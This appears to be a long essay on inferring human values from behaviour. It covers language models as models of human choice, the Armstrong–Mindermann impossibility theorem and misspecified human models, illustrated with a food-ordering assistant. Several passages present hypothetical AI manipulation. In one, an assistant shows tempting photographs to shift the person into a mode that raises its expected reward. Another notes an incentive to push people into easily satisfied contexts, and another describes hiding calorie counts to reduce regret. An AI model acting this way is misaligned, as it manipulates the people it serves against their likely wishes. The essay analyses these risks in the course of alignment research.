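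By Bayes' rule, a red light multiplies the odds in favor of a button by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so one press can raise its probability from 25% to 37.5%. A green light would instead lower it to about 6%. A perfect Bayesian keeps pressing the most probable available button, then names the most probable one, and is right 67.8% of the time. The 46 people who finished the experiment were right about 61% of the time, and the best language models did about as well.

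The researchers then separated mistakes in gathering evidence from mistakes in using it. To do this, they calculated how often a player would have been right by applying Bayes' rule perfectly to the evidence the player had collected.

| | Lost by pressing the wrong buttons | Lost by drawing the wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Language models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

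The totals are nearly the same, at 7.3 and 8.0 points, but people were better at choosing what to look at and the models were better at working out what it meant. If someone else chose the buttons, people would lose their advantage and the models would probably do better. An AI that predicted people's success rate from the models' would then be wrong, even though the two rates were close in the original game.

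Extended reasoning made the models more like people in that they remembered evidence better and acted on it more decisively. Training on human choices, as in the Centaur models, did not have this effect. Those models performed near chance, no better than comparable versions of Llama, and remembered and used evidence very differently from people. That is a serious failure for a model of human behavior on a fairly simple new task.

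Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found a similar mismatch in shopping. They asked 12 language models to choose between standard and premium versions of products such as jam, describing the purchase in some questions as a treat and in others as a routine replacement. Like people, all 12 models chose the premium version more often when it was a treat, on average more than twice as often.

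According to one theory, people do this because thinking of something as a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. Sun and colleagues tested whether models fit this theory by varying the prices and descriptions for the ten models that allowed the necessary measurements. Both changes appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and wording. In 62%, one appeared without the other, and in 12% both went in the opposite direction. They compared the models with a theory rather than with people who answered the same questions, so the mismatch could partly reflect a flaw in the theory.

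If the theory is right, the difference matters as soon as prices change. If a shop doubles the price of its best jam, a person buying a treat might hardly notice, while a model that was right about their previous purchases might predict that they will switch to the cheaper jar. Sun and colleagues also found that larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably make the choices more humanlike.

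Models can share people's inconsistencies too. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked two leading models to solve a problem using Bayes' rule and then to judge someone who had given the same statistically sound answer. People sometimes criticize others for a judgment they would make themselves, and the models did something similar. So a model that uses Bayes' rule correctly may not apply it when judging someone else's reasoning.

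### Which part of the behavior is a mistake?

Centaur's forecasts don't distinguish between doughnut orders a person regrets and ones they endorse. It was trained only to predict choices, so a lapse counted the same as a considered decision, and no part of the model represents what a person values separately from the mistakes they make.

A method can predict a person's moves well without learning what the person wants. In their experiment, Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted a simulated person's moves on new maps, with the same rewards but different walls. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, the best predictor was a version that learned the planner and rewards together without starting near rationality. It predicted 72% of the moves, but acting on its inferred rewards collected only 3% of the maximum. The exact calculation predicted just 26% of the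 moves, yet acting on its inferred rewards collected 98%. Several moves were often equally good, so a method could infer the person's goal correctly and still predict the wrong move. But anyone choosing between these two methods by their predictions would have picked the one that failed to learn what the person wanted.

Describing people more realistically can make their values harder to identify. If a man buys lottery tickets and drives without a seat belt, a model that assumes perfect rationality implies that the tickets are worth the price to him and that he hardly minds the risk of dying. A more realistic model also allows that he overestimates his chance of winning, enjoys the anticipation or buys tickets out of habit. Any of these could explain the purchases, so the model no longer determines how much he values the tickets.

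Researchers can narrow the choice by adding an assumption. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, starting the network near rationality raised the average reward it collected across all twelve people from 3% to 86%. But researchers can't learn such an assumption from the behavior alone, since the version without it predicted the behavior at least as well.

One possible assumption is that an AI should interpret people as they interpret each other, in terms of beliefs, desires and occasional lapses. The correlation of 0.97 that Liu and colleagues found suggests that language models can already do this in simple cases. The AI would then share people's tendency to assume that others are rational. But people can do better when they know someone's history, as the onlookers in Evans and colleagues' study did with the doughnut shop.

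Liu and colleagues propose training one model to match how people behave and another to match how people expect each other to behave. A food assistant could use the first to forecast a midnight doughnut order. To decide whether to encourage that order, it would need evidence that neither model provides, such as what the person says about the doughnut the next day.

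## Why behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from wishes

Christiano proposed a thought experiment in which an AI has unlimited data on human behaviour and still has difficulty separating mistakes from wishes. Even after watching someone order food from many menus and at all hours, an assistant might not know which doughnuts they wanted and which were lapses.

### The easy goal inference problem

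Suppose an AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of experiences. For the food assistant, the table would give the person's order for every menu, hour and history, including ones that will never come up. The AI has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem", because a real assistant would have only a few hundred orders and an ordinary computer. He thinks even this version is wide open.

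The table would be enough for imitating the person, but it doesn't show which of their actions are mistakes, and the AI needs that information to do better than they do. Ordinary machine learning can't supply it, because it improves a model by checking predictions against data, and two accounts of someone's mistakes that predict the same table get the same score.

Christiano doesn't expect cognitive science to solve this problem. If there is a principled answer to what the human brain optimizes, he thinks it is probably something like reproductive success, which people don't want an assistant to pursue for them. He suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

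### One set of orders, five explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann formalized this difficulty as a theorem. They assume that the AI knows the person's policy π and the environment perfectly, so further observation can't help. A planner p and a reward function R are "compatible" with the policy if p(R) = π, and the AI must choose among the compatible pairs.

Behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function. We can define a planner that returns the person's policy π whatever reward function it receives. Paired with any reward function R, this planner reproduces the person's behaviour, so R could be what the person wants. The proof is this short because the theorem allows every conceivable planner, including ones nobody would recognize as a way of thinking.

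Take a person who always orders the healthy meal at lunch and the doughnut at midnight. At least five explanations fit:

| Explanation | How the person chooses | What they value | What an AI serving those values would order (lunch, midnight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted at midnight | Best option at lunch, always the doughnut at midnight | Healthy meal 1, doughnut −1 | Healthy, healthy |
| The reverse of that | Worst option at lunch, always the doughnut at midnight | Healthy meal −1, doughnut 1 | Doughnut, doughnut |
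| Wants whatever they do | Best option | 1 for what they order, 0 for the other | Healthy, doughnut |
| Hates whatever they do | Worst option | −1 for what they order, 0 for the other | Doughnut, healthy |
| Wants nothing | Follows the table, ignoring value | 0 for everything | Anything |

The predictions are identical, yet the last column contains every possible combination of meals.

The second row comes from the first by a general method. Suppose a planner p turns the reward function R into the person's behaviour, and let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would to its negative. Given −R, −p produces the same behaviour, because the two reversals cancel. Every explanation, however sensible, therefore has a counterpart with the opposite reward function that fits the behaviour equally well.

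Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* that, whatever the AI does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Their proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Suppose the AI orders two meals for someone, each worth 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Getting both wrong gives a regret of 4. If the AI orders two healthy meals, its regret is 0 if the person prefers healthy food and 4 if they prefer doughnuts. For any other plan the two figures also add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more. Tossing a coin at each meal would guarantee an expected regret of no more than 2, so even complete knowledge of the person's behaviour gives the AI no better worst-case guarantee than a coin toss.

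This problem is more serious than the one in the gym example, where the AI knew the planner and still could not choose between two reward functions. It also differs from the ambiguity that arises with perfectly rational people, most of which an AI can resolve by watching them in enough different environments. Watching an irrational person in more environments may not help.

The theorem doesn't rule out successful inference in practice. Evans and colleagues' program produced sensible conclusions about the doughnut shop and the vegetarian café. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, though, it included only six planners, none of them perverse, so the researchers had excluded the other explanations before the program received any behavioural data.

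### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Most of the explanations in the table look contrived, but Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, does not remove them. Armstrong and Mindermann test the rule by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. By this measure, the contrived explanations are among the simplest.

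The shortest program for the intended explanation, the one a sensible observer would give, contains a planner and a reward function. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function produces the person's whole policy. A few more lines turn that policy into the explanation that people want whatever they do, by scoring the action in the policy 1 and every other action 0, then picking the highest score. The shortest program for this explanation is therefore at most a few lines longer than the one for the intended explanation. The same is true of the explanations that people want nothing or that they hate everything they do. The perverse twin is also about as long as the intended explanation, because picking the lowest score takes about as much code as picking the highest, and reversing the signs in a list of values barely changes its length.

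The proof of this assumes a suitable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann require basic operations, such as reversing a sign, to be short in that language, because otherwise someone could invent one in which a single symbol stands for the intended explanation. Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help, because the explanation that a person wants nothing takes no longer to run than the policy itself.

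They also conjecture that the intended explanation is much longer than the contrived ones, because it has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The intended explanation would have to include the exact size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The contrived explanations don't need this detail, because under them a person either wants whatever they do and never makes a mistake, or hates whatever they do and always makes the worst possible mistake.

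A program for the intended explanation would also have to specify whose judgements about rationality it reflects, because people's judgements differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

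One objection to the conjecture is that if people really do act by applying something like a planner to something like a reward function, the intended explanation could itself be the shortest program for their behaviour, much as the laws of physics and a starting state may be the shortest description of what happens in the universe. The contrived explanations would then be slightly longer, because each would have to contain the intended one to generate the policy. The complexity of human values does not answer this objection, because the behaviour they produce is complex too.

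But the objection works only if the brain divides fairly neatly into wants and a method of pursuing them, and Christiano's picture of many interacting processes makes that doubtful. Even if the brain does divide this way, the perverse twin is about as short as the intended explanation, so an AI that looked for the simplest explanation couldn't tell whether to order two healthy meals or two doughnuts.

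### Tempted, or wanting something else

Two explanations matter for modes. One is that the person is tempted at midnight against their wishes, and the other is that they want different things in the evening. People often explain each other's behaviour in both ways, so these explanations are harder to dismiss than the idea that a person hates everything they do, which nobody seriously believes.

Armstrong and Mindermann analyse a case with the same structure, in which an AI can change how a person behaves, for example through manipulative advertising or, at the extreme, brain surgery. If midnight takes the place of the manipulation, their analysis leaves three explanations:

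- The person chooses rationally all day, but their wants change at midnight.
- Their wants stay the same, and temptation takes over at midnight.
- Temptation takes over at midnight, but it happens to deliver what they want at that hour.

The last would fit someone who grabs a doughnut without thinking and is glad afterwards. The orders rule out only a person who is rational both times and wants the same thing each time.

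The same ambiguity remains if the person is less consistent, and orders the doughnut 10% of the time at lunch and 70% of the time at midnight. An assistant that assumes that wants change infers a different preference for each hour. One that assumes temptation infers that the lunch preference holds all day, and attributes the midnight rate to a different way of choosing. Both accounts give any record of orders the same probability, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them, even after 10,000 orders.

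Observing other kinds of behaviour may still not show whether the midnight doughnuts are lapses. Suppose the person orders at noon for delivery at midnight, and picks the healthy meal. This suggests that the doughnuts are lapses, but it also fits someone whose wants change, who at noon wants their later self to eat well and at midnight no longer cares. Most people would side with the noon order, and they may be right, but they would be assuming that plans made calmly and in advance have more authority, which the orders alone cannot show.

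Simply asking the person does not help either. The complete policy includes everything the person would say, so the theorem covers speech too. "I wish I hadn't eaten that" may express a wish, or it may be politeness towards a friend on a diet. To tell which, an assistant has to assume something about when people mean what they say.

Leaving the question open also has dangers, because an AI that is unsure may have a reason to change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a calculation that can be adapted to the food assistant. Suppose that photographs on the menu put the person in the tempted mode. A day without photographs is worth 6 to them. A day with photographs is worth 5 if the resulting doughnuts are lapses, but 20 if the person's wants really have changed. An assistant that gives the second possibility a 10% chance calculates that a day with photographs has an expected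 value of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5, so it shows the photographs even though it is 90% confident that they make the person's day worse.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann propose giving the AI "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they choose. These assumptions favour one pairing of wants and ways of choosing over another that would produce the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues made such an assumption when they initialised their network to model people as nearly rational.

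Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a spelling bee contestant who gets a letter wrong, calls himself an idiot, turns red and looks at the floor. His behaviour alone doesn't show whether he wanted to spell the word correctly. An AI could conclude that he did if it assumed that shame and regret are signs that someone failed to get what they wanted.

People constantly make assumptions about which behaviour is a mistake and which reflects a preference, and they often agree. Almost everyone would call it a bias if someone offered more for a box of chocolates after writing down a high number, and a preference if they offered more because the chocolates taste better. Opinions will probably differ if they offer less because the seller is rude. In each case one detail changes the offer, and only a judgement about which details ought to matter separates bias from preference. Armstrong and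 Mindermann argue that because their theorem applies to human observers too, people's agreement must come from shared assumptions not learned from observation.

Given such assumptions, preferring simpler theories becomes useful again. Once an AI accepts that one contestant's shame indicates a failure, the simplest theory is that other people's shame usually does too, so people would not have to label every instance of shame.

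Banning the contrived explanations one at a time isn't enough, because an AI could divide situations into two groups and use a different contrived explanation for each. It could conclude, for example, that a person wants whatever they do at lunch and wants nothing at midnight. The assumptions must include positive claims about what wanting is like, but the AI must not treat them as goals. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against building an AI that simply minimizes shame or regret. A food assistant that did this might hide the calorie counts.

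A more serious limitation is that people agree least about the cases where the AI most needs help. Nearly everyone can tell that a person who keeps resetting a forgotten password doesn't enjoy it. But the onlookers in Evans and colleagues' study split almost evenly over whether the character who mostly ate doughnuts preferred the café. An AI could therefore use people's agreement to classify the password resets as mistakes, but not to decide whether eating a doughnut at midnight is a mistake or who may call it one.

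Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest the more general assumption that people are resource-rational. They propose it as a way to interpret mistakes without listing every bias, and say it may avoid the problem in the theorem. This assumption would count against a perverse planner, since always picking the worst option is a poor use of any amount of thought. It also gives more weight to choices people made after longer deliberation, which favours the lunch orders.

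Assuming that people use their limited resources well is less helpful against the other explanations of their behaviour. If a person wants exactly what they do, they are using their resources very well, so the AI would need a further assumption about which wants are plausible. Someone who has come to want a doughnut by midnight can also order one quickly and rationally. If the person spends ten seconds on the midnight order and two minutes on lunch, the AI has some reason to trust the lunch choice more, but people also decide quickly when they know what they want.

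### Looking at how the mind works

The theorem concerns what an AI can learn from a person's output, so another possible reply is to examine the process that produces that output. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, and only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat it. Based on the cards alone, the chance that he holds that pair is 1 in 990, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold, which means giving up the hand, or call, which means matching Bob's bet and comparing hands. She calls.

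Alice may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Her call fits wanting the money if she expected to win because of her cards, and it fits wanting to flatter Bob if she expected to lose because of his confidence.

Someone who could read Alice's thinking as a computer program would see the difference. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both produce the same action, but the inputs and the direction of the test show what she wants.

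This does avoid the theorem, but it depends on knowing what the parts of the program mean. The variables in Alice's program have helpful names, but neurons have no labels, so a researcher who found two connected systems in a brain would still have to decide which one held beliefs and which held wants. They might assume that wants change more slowly than beliefs. That is plausible, but it is another assumption, and it would misread anyone whose wants really do change every evening.

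If a scan showed that the person's midnight orders come from a fast process that responds to photographs and isn't affected by thoughts of the next morning, that would be good evidence that they have two modes. It would also make temptation a more plausible explanation, because most people think a choice expresses someone's wishes better when they have considered the consequences. But the scan can't establish that principle. People fully endorse plenty of choices they make without thinking about tomorrow, such as laughing at a joke or hugging a friend.

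People face a version of this problem when they interpret their own feelings. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* treats feelings of reward and disgust as evidence about a person's values, though other causes can explain that evidence away. In its example, someone feels disgust at eating escamoles, an insect dish, but knows that they are automatically averse to putting insects in their mouth, so they take the disgust as weaker evidence that they dislike the food. Similarly, an assistant could discount a craving that appears only when the menu has photographs, but it would need to know already that the effect of taste is related to the person's values and the effect of the photographs is not.

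### Inferring values from other values

Even an AI that interpreted every observed choice correctly would know only part of what someone wants. De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had an opportunity to show it. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either.

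He can infer this because people value many things for the sake of others. A scorpion threatens health and safety, which the cousin almost certainly cares about. De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI could make the same kind of inference if it represented why people value things as well as how much. He proposes that the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they value:

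V(outcome) = intrinsic value + sum of its expected effects on other valued outcomes

Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and believes a vaccine would reduce her risk from 20% to 8%. The vaccine's effect is worth 12 to her. If the injection itself is worth −2, being vaccinated is worth 10. If she learns she is already immune, the effect disappears and being vaccinated is worth −2. An AI that had recorded only that vaccination is rewarding would keep booking vaccinations for her.

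This is a promising way to extrapolate because it covers situations nobody has experienced. De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI could infer people's dislike of unprecedented catastrophes from more basic values in the same way. The inference is especially safe when it barely depends on the details. For example, almost any plausible set of human values makes a scorpion in the bedroom unwelcome at any time of day.

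However, the method only works if the AI already knows some of the person's values and those values are rationally connected to the new one. An irrational mode can interfere with both. Suppose the assistant knows that the person rates the taste of a doughnut at 6 and of a healthy meal at 3. If they choose rationally, ordering the healthy meal at lunch implies that its health benefits are worth more than 3 to them, while ordering the doughnut at midnight implies that they are worth less than 3. An assistant that relied on the midnight orders would undervalue the person's health. It might also carry that error over to a blood-pressure check they have never been offered, because the structure that extends correct values to new situations also extends mistaken ones.

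If the assistant instead starts from the lunch orders, it can infer that the person would be better off with a healthy meal at midnight, even if they have never ordered one then. That conclusion is useful for understanding their wishes, but it predicts their midnight orders badly, since they will order the doughnut 70% of the time. It still depends on the assistant having chosen lunch as the starting point.

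De Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do when a value depends on a false belief. He describes someone who smokes only because they wrongly think it hardly affects their health. His formula can identify that belief, but it does not determine whether an AI should supply the cigarettes. The tempted person raises a further difficulty. They may know what doughnuts do to their health and order one anyway, in which case correcting their beliefs would change nothing.

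### Doing without a hidden reward function

All of these replies are attempts to recover a reward function behind the person's behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is the wrong starting point. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values when they have to choose, rather than carrying around a complete set. Sometimes those values don't settle the choice. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom may neither prefer one nor regard them as equally good.

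One proposal describes decisions in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, decide. The person first judges the options separately by each relevant value, such as health or comfort. They then weigh these judgements against one another in a way that depends on context and may leave some options unranked. Finally, they act on the result.

Suppose the healthy meal scores 10 for health and 3 for comfort, while the doughnut scores 2 and 9. At lunch the person gives health a weight of 0.7 and comfort 0.3, so the healthy meal wins by 7.9 to 4.1. At midnight they reverse the weights, and the doughnut wins by 6.9 to 5.1. The scores have not changed, and neither ranking has to be a mistake. On this view, there may be no true ranking of the two foods for an AI to find.

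The three stages are a more believable picture of the midnight order than a fixed ranking with an error added, but the ambiguity remains. The midnight weights could be a reasonable response to a hard day, or the photographs could have caused them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may not be enough to identify people's values, and they suggest drawing on what language models have learned about concepts such as health. They also acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones.

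One proposal is to replace preference matching with standards that suit an AI's role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and avoids extending their preferences from one context to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision instead of deciding for them. It respects their values, which may take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also considers other people's interests, and may refuse to harm them.

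Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. People who compare a chatbot's responses usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful the responses are, rather than which they would personally enjoy. The researchers still accept reward functions for limited tasks where people know how to weigh their values, such as buying groceries. The food assistant shows how narrow such a task may have to be, since ordering dinner at noon can be a different context from ordering it at midnight.

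An AI with a separate reward function for each context also has an incentive to manipulate the person if it adds up its rewards across contexts. It gains by moving them into whichever context is easiest to satisfy, as in the calculation about photographs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an AI that ranks outcomes within a given sequence of contexts but has no preference between different sequences, though they admit it is unclear how to build this at scale. The food assistant would then try to do well at lunch and at midnight without any reason to bring on the midnight mode.

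An assistant can follow much of the ideal of a good assistant without a theory of what the person really wants. For example, it can avoid showing photographs to provoke an order while remaining unsure whether the midnight doughnut is a lapse. But to put someone's values ahead of their request, the assistant must distinguish the two, which is the original problem. The standards for a good assistant are themselves normative assumptions, with the advantage that people can read, dispute and change them. They also don't predict behaviour. To anticipate what the person will order at midnight, the assistant still needs a model of how they decide, and that model can be wrong.

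## How errors in the model of a person grow in new situations

The bingo-cage students who ignored the prior lost little by it, because the priors lay between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose one of them later takes a medical test for a condition that affects 1 person in 1,000. The test detects 99% of cases and gives a false positive to 5% of healthy people. Of 100,000 people tested, 99 of the 100 with the condition test positive, and so do 4,995 of the healthy people. The probability that someone who tests positive has the condition is therefore 99 / 5,094, or about 2%. Someone who ignores the prior uses only the 99% and the 5%, and gets 0.99 / 1.04, or about 95%.

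An AI that modelled this student as a perfect Bayesian would have predicted the student's beliefs fairly well in the cages. Ignoring a prior of 1/3 doubles the odds, which changes a probability by at most 17 percentage points. The same mistake with a prior of 1 in 1,000 multiplies the odds by 999, and the AI's forecast of the student's belief is wrong by 93 points.

Learning the student's rule from the cages helps only if the AI learns it precisely. Suppose people depart from Bayes' rule only in c, the weight on the prior in Mu and colleagues' model. The error in their log odds is proportional to (1 − c) times the size of the log prior odds, so it grows as the condition gets rarer, even if c stays the same. In the cages, the estimates of two people with c at 0.5 and 0.9 never differ by more than 7 percentage points. After the medical test, the first person puts the chance of having the condition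 at 39%, and the second puts it at 4%.

Real people do go badly wrong in this range. For *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students. The sample was small, and all the problems used percentages. Earlier studies found that people do better when the same numbers appear as counts of patients, so changing the format alone may change the rule a doctor follows.

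One example, from Germany's public health institute, concerns a rapid coronavirus test that detects 80% of infections and gives a negative result for 98% of uninfected people. A positive result means an 82% chance of infection if 10% of people have the virus, but only a 2% chance if 5 in 10,000 do. A doctor who ignores how common the virus is would say 98% in both cases. An assistant that observed this doctor during an outbreak, when 10% of people were infected, would find an error of 16 points and might reasonably treat it as harmless, but the error would grow to 96 points once infections fell to 5 in 10,000.

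A new situation may not look new. In one morning, a doctor could see two mothers with the same positive result on a prenatal screening test. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean* describes one such test, for which a positive result means a 2% chance of a chromosomal abnormality if the mother is 20 and a 34% chance if she is 42.

Inattention may explain part of this pattern. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* models people as starting from the strength of evidence they have learned from experience to expect, then adjusting only partly for the features of the current case. If they always make, say, half the needed adjustment, their error is small in familiar cases and grows steadily as cases become less familiar. An AI that learns about people from their routine decisions would then observe them where their errors are smallest.

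### New people and new problems

A new situation can involve different people, different choices or both. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) separated the two using experiments in which people named the guaranteed payment they considered as good as a gamble. They fitted models to some groups of people and tested the models on others. Two of the four models came from economics, and the other two were flexible machine-learning algorithms with no built-in theory of choice.

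The flexible algorithms usually predicted slightly better within a group. To compare performance on new groups, Andrews and colleagues divided each model's error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, the better-known economic model, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

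When the researchers kept only the groups that had faced the same gambles, the gap between the methods almost vanished. This suggests that the flexible algorithms predicted new people's choices about as well as the economic models did, and that their extra error came mostly from new gambles. If food orders work the same way, an assistant should be better at predicting what a new customer will order from a familiar menu than what a regular customer will order from a new menu. The economic models were safer, but their ratio of 2.62 is still a large error.

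A model can also predict people's choices closely but misjudge how those choices would change. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations*, simulated people who repeatedly chose among four options with drifting payoffs. In one condition, their choices depended only on the payoffs they had received, apart from some random choices. A language model trained on 1,000 records of these choices gave the choices of new simulated people a typical probability of 68%, compared with 70% under the rule that generated them.

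Xie then replaced each person's payoffs with someone else's but kept the recorded choices. Under the true rule, those choices now had a typical probability of 9%, because someone who received the new payoffs would usually have chosen differently. The language model still gave them 56%. It relied heavily on the pattern of earlier choices, which normally works because earlier payoffs shaped that pattern. An assistant with the same weakness would keep predicting a customer's usual order after the restaurant had changed the recipe.

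### How a wrong assumption becomes a wrong value

A model is misspecified when its assumptions rule out the process that produced the data. An AI using such a model can infer the wrong values, for example when a person has a bias that isn't on the AI's list.

Steinhardt and Evans show how this happens when an AI is wrong about what a person knows. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the AI assumes people know everything relevant, it cannot conclude that the person wanted a drink there, so it infers that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about their wishes. The AI may also have mistaken beliefs about facts it cannot observe. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026)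 shows mathematically how such beliefs add to the usual error that limited data causes in the inferred reward.

Good predictions can hide a mistake of this kind. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a few small mistakes about how the person pursues it would make it less accurate than the first. An AI that chose the more accurate model could then choose the wrong one. When a shortcut to the goal appears, it will predict that the person keeps doing boring work, and if it is trying to be helpful, it may give them more of that work.

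The AI can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping keeps them from noticing a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets infers that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

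Freedman and colleagues simulated several versions of this mistake on small maps. Most did little damage, and the median regret was zero for every version. The worst version had an average regret of about 2.1, while the two versions most like it averaged 0.2 or less. In the worst version, the robot overlooked some of the person's real options and credited them with better ones they didn't have. A person who took the least bad of several poor routes could then appear to have picked the worst route on the robot's list, and the robot inferred that they wanted the opposite of what they wanted.

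Midnight orders could mislead an assistant in the same way. Suppose only two places still deliver at that hour, one selling doughnuts and the other fried chicken, and the person chooses a doughnut because it's the lighter option. An assistant that doesn't know about the fried chicken and believes the salad bar is open would think the person had rejected a salad for a doughnut, and could wrongly infer that they gave in to temptation.

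### When a wrong model is worse than none

Chan and colleagues measured the harm from assuming the wrong bias by simulating people with known biases, each produced by altering one part of the Bellman equation. They placed them in twenty random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The AI observed up to 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly. The researchers checked how much probability it gave to the true reward function.

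When the AI treated biased people as noisily rational, it could end up giving the truth less probability than the 1 in 64 it had started with. In those cases, it would have done better to ignore their behaviour. A gridworld, in which people walked between squares with different rewards, shows why. A short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because a larger one lay beyond the few steps they planned ahead. The AI assumed the person had considered both, so it inferred that the small reward was worth nearly as much as the large one. Watching the person make the same walk again would only have made the AI more confident in this mistake, leaving it less reason to ask what the person valued.

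In many cases, the AI did much better by assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength than by treating people's errors as noise. It also helped to model short-sighted people as discounting future rewards heavily when they actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead, or the reverse. This is encouraging for an assistant that can detect that someone struggles with temptation but not how much.

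Chan and colleagues also found that biased people can reveal more about their wishes than rational ones, if the AI models the bias correctly. Suppose a meal is worth either 1 or 2 to a person and the alternative is worth 0. A perfectly rational person takes the meal in both cases, so their choices don't reveal which value is right. With β at 1, a noisily rational person takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 88% of the time if it is worth 2, so an AI that knows β can learn the value from how often they take the meal.

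In the random environments, every bias except loss aversion had some strength at which the AI learned more than it did from rational people, given enough data. Fairly strong optimism was the most informative. The researchers found the same effect in a driving simulation, where a driver merged between two cars and the AI had to work out which of four weights the driver put on speed:

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability the AI gave to the true weight |
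|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

An accuracy of 25% is no better than guessing among four possibilities. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences. Those who planned fewer steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their preference.

To benefit from this, the AI needs a precise model of the bias, and each of these simulated people kept the same bias throughout. If someone plans ahead at lunch and is short-sighted at midnight, an AI that knew which mode was active could learn a lot from both. If it mixed them up, it would apply the wrong model to each.

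### Two theorems about nearly correct models

No model of a real person will be exactly right, so a more practical question is whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about this.

They measure the error in the model of a person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

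model error = sum over actions of true probability × log(true probability / model's probability)

If someone orders the doughnut 70% of the time, the error in the model's prediction is 0.02 when it predicts 60% and 1.03 when it predicts 10%. The error in the inferred values is the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters of the reward function.

The discouraging theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any model the AI assumes, any record of behaviour and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in the inferred values is more than half the largest possible. The model's error for this person stays within the limit in every situation, and every recorded action was the one the person was most likely to take.

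Suppose customers set the spiciness of a curry anywhere from 0 to 1, and an assistant sees one order at exactly 1 and infers that the customer loves hot food. But people who want mild food might have a compulsion to pick numbers extremely close to 1. If the range of those numbers is narrow enough, the compulsion barely changes the overall probabilities, so the assistant's model is almost perfect. Its inference can still be wrong, because the one order it saw falls inside that range. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to be exactly where the data are.

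The encouraging theorem rules these cases out with a condition called strong log-concavity, and then gives a limit:

expected squared error in values ≤ (2 / c) × average model error

The condition holds if, for every action, a plot of the logarithm of its probability against the reward parameter bends downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. As the parameter increases, an action's probability can therefore rise and then fall, but it cannot rise again.

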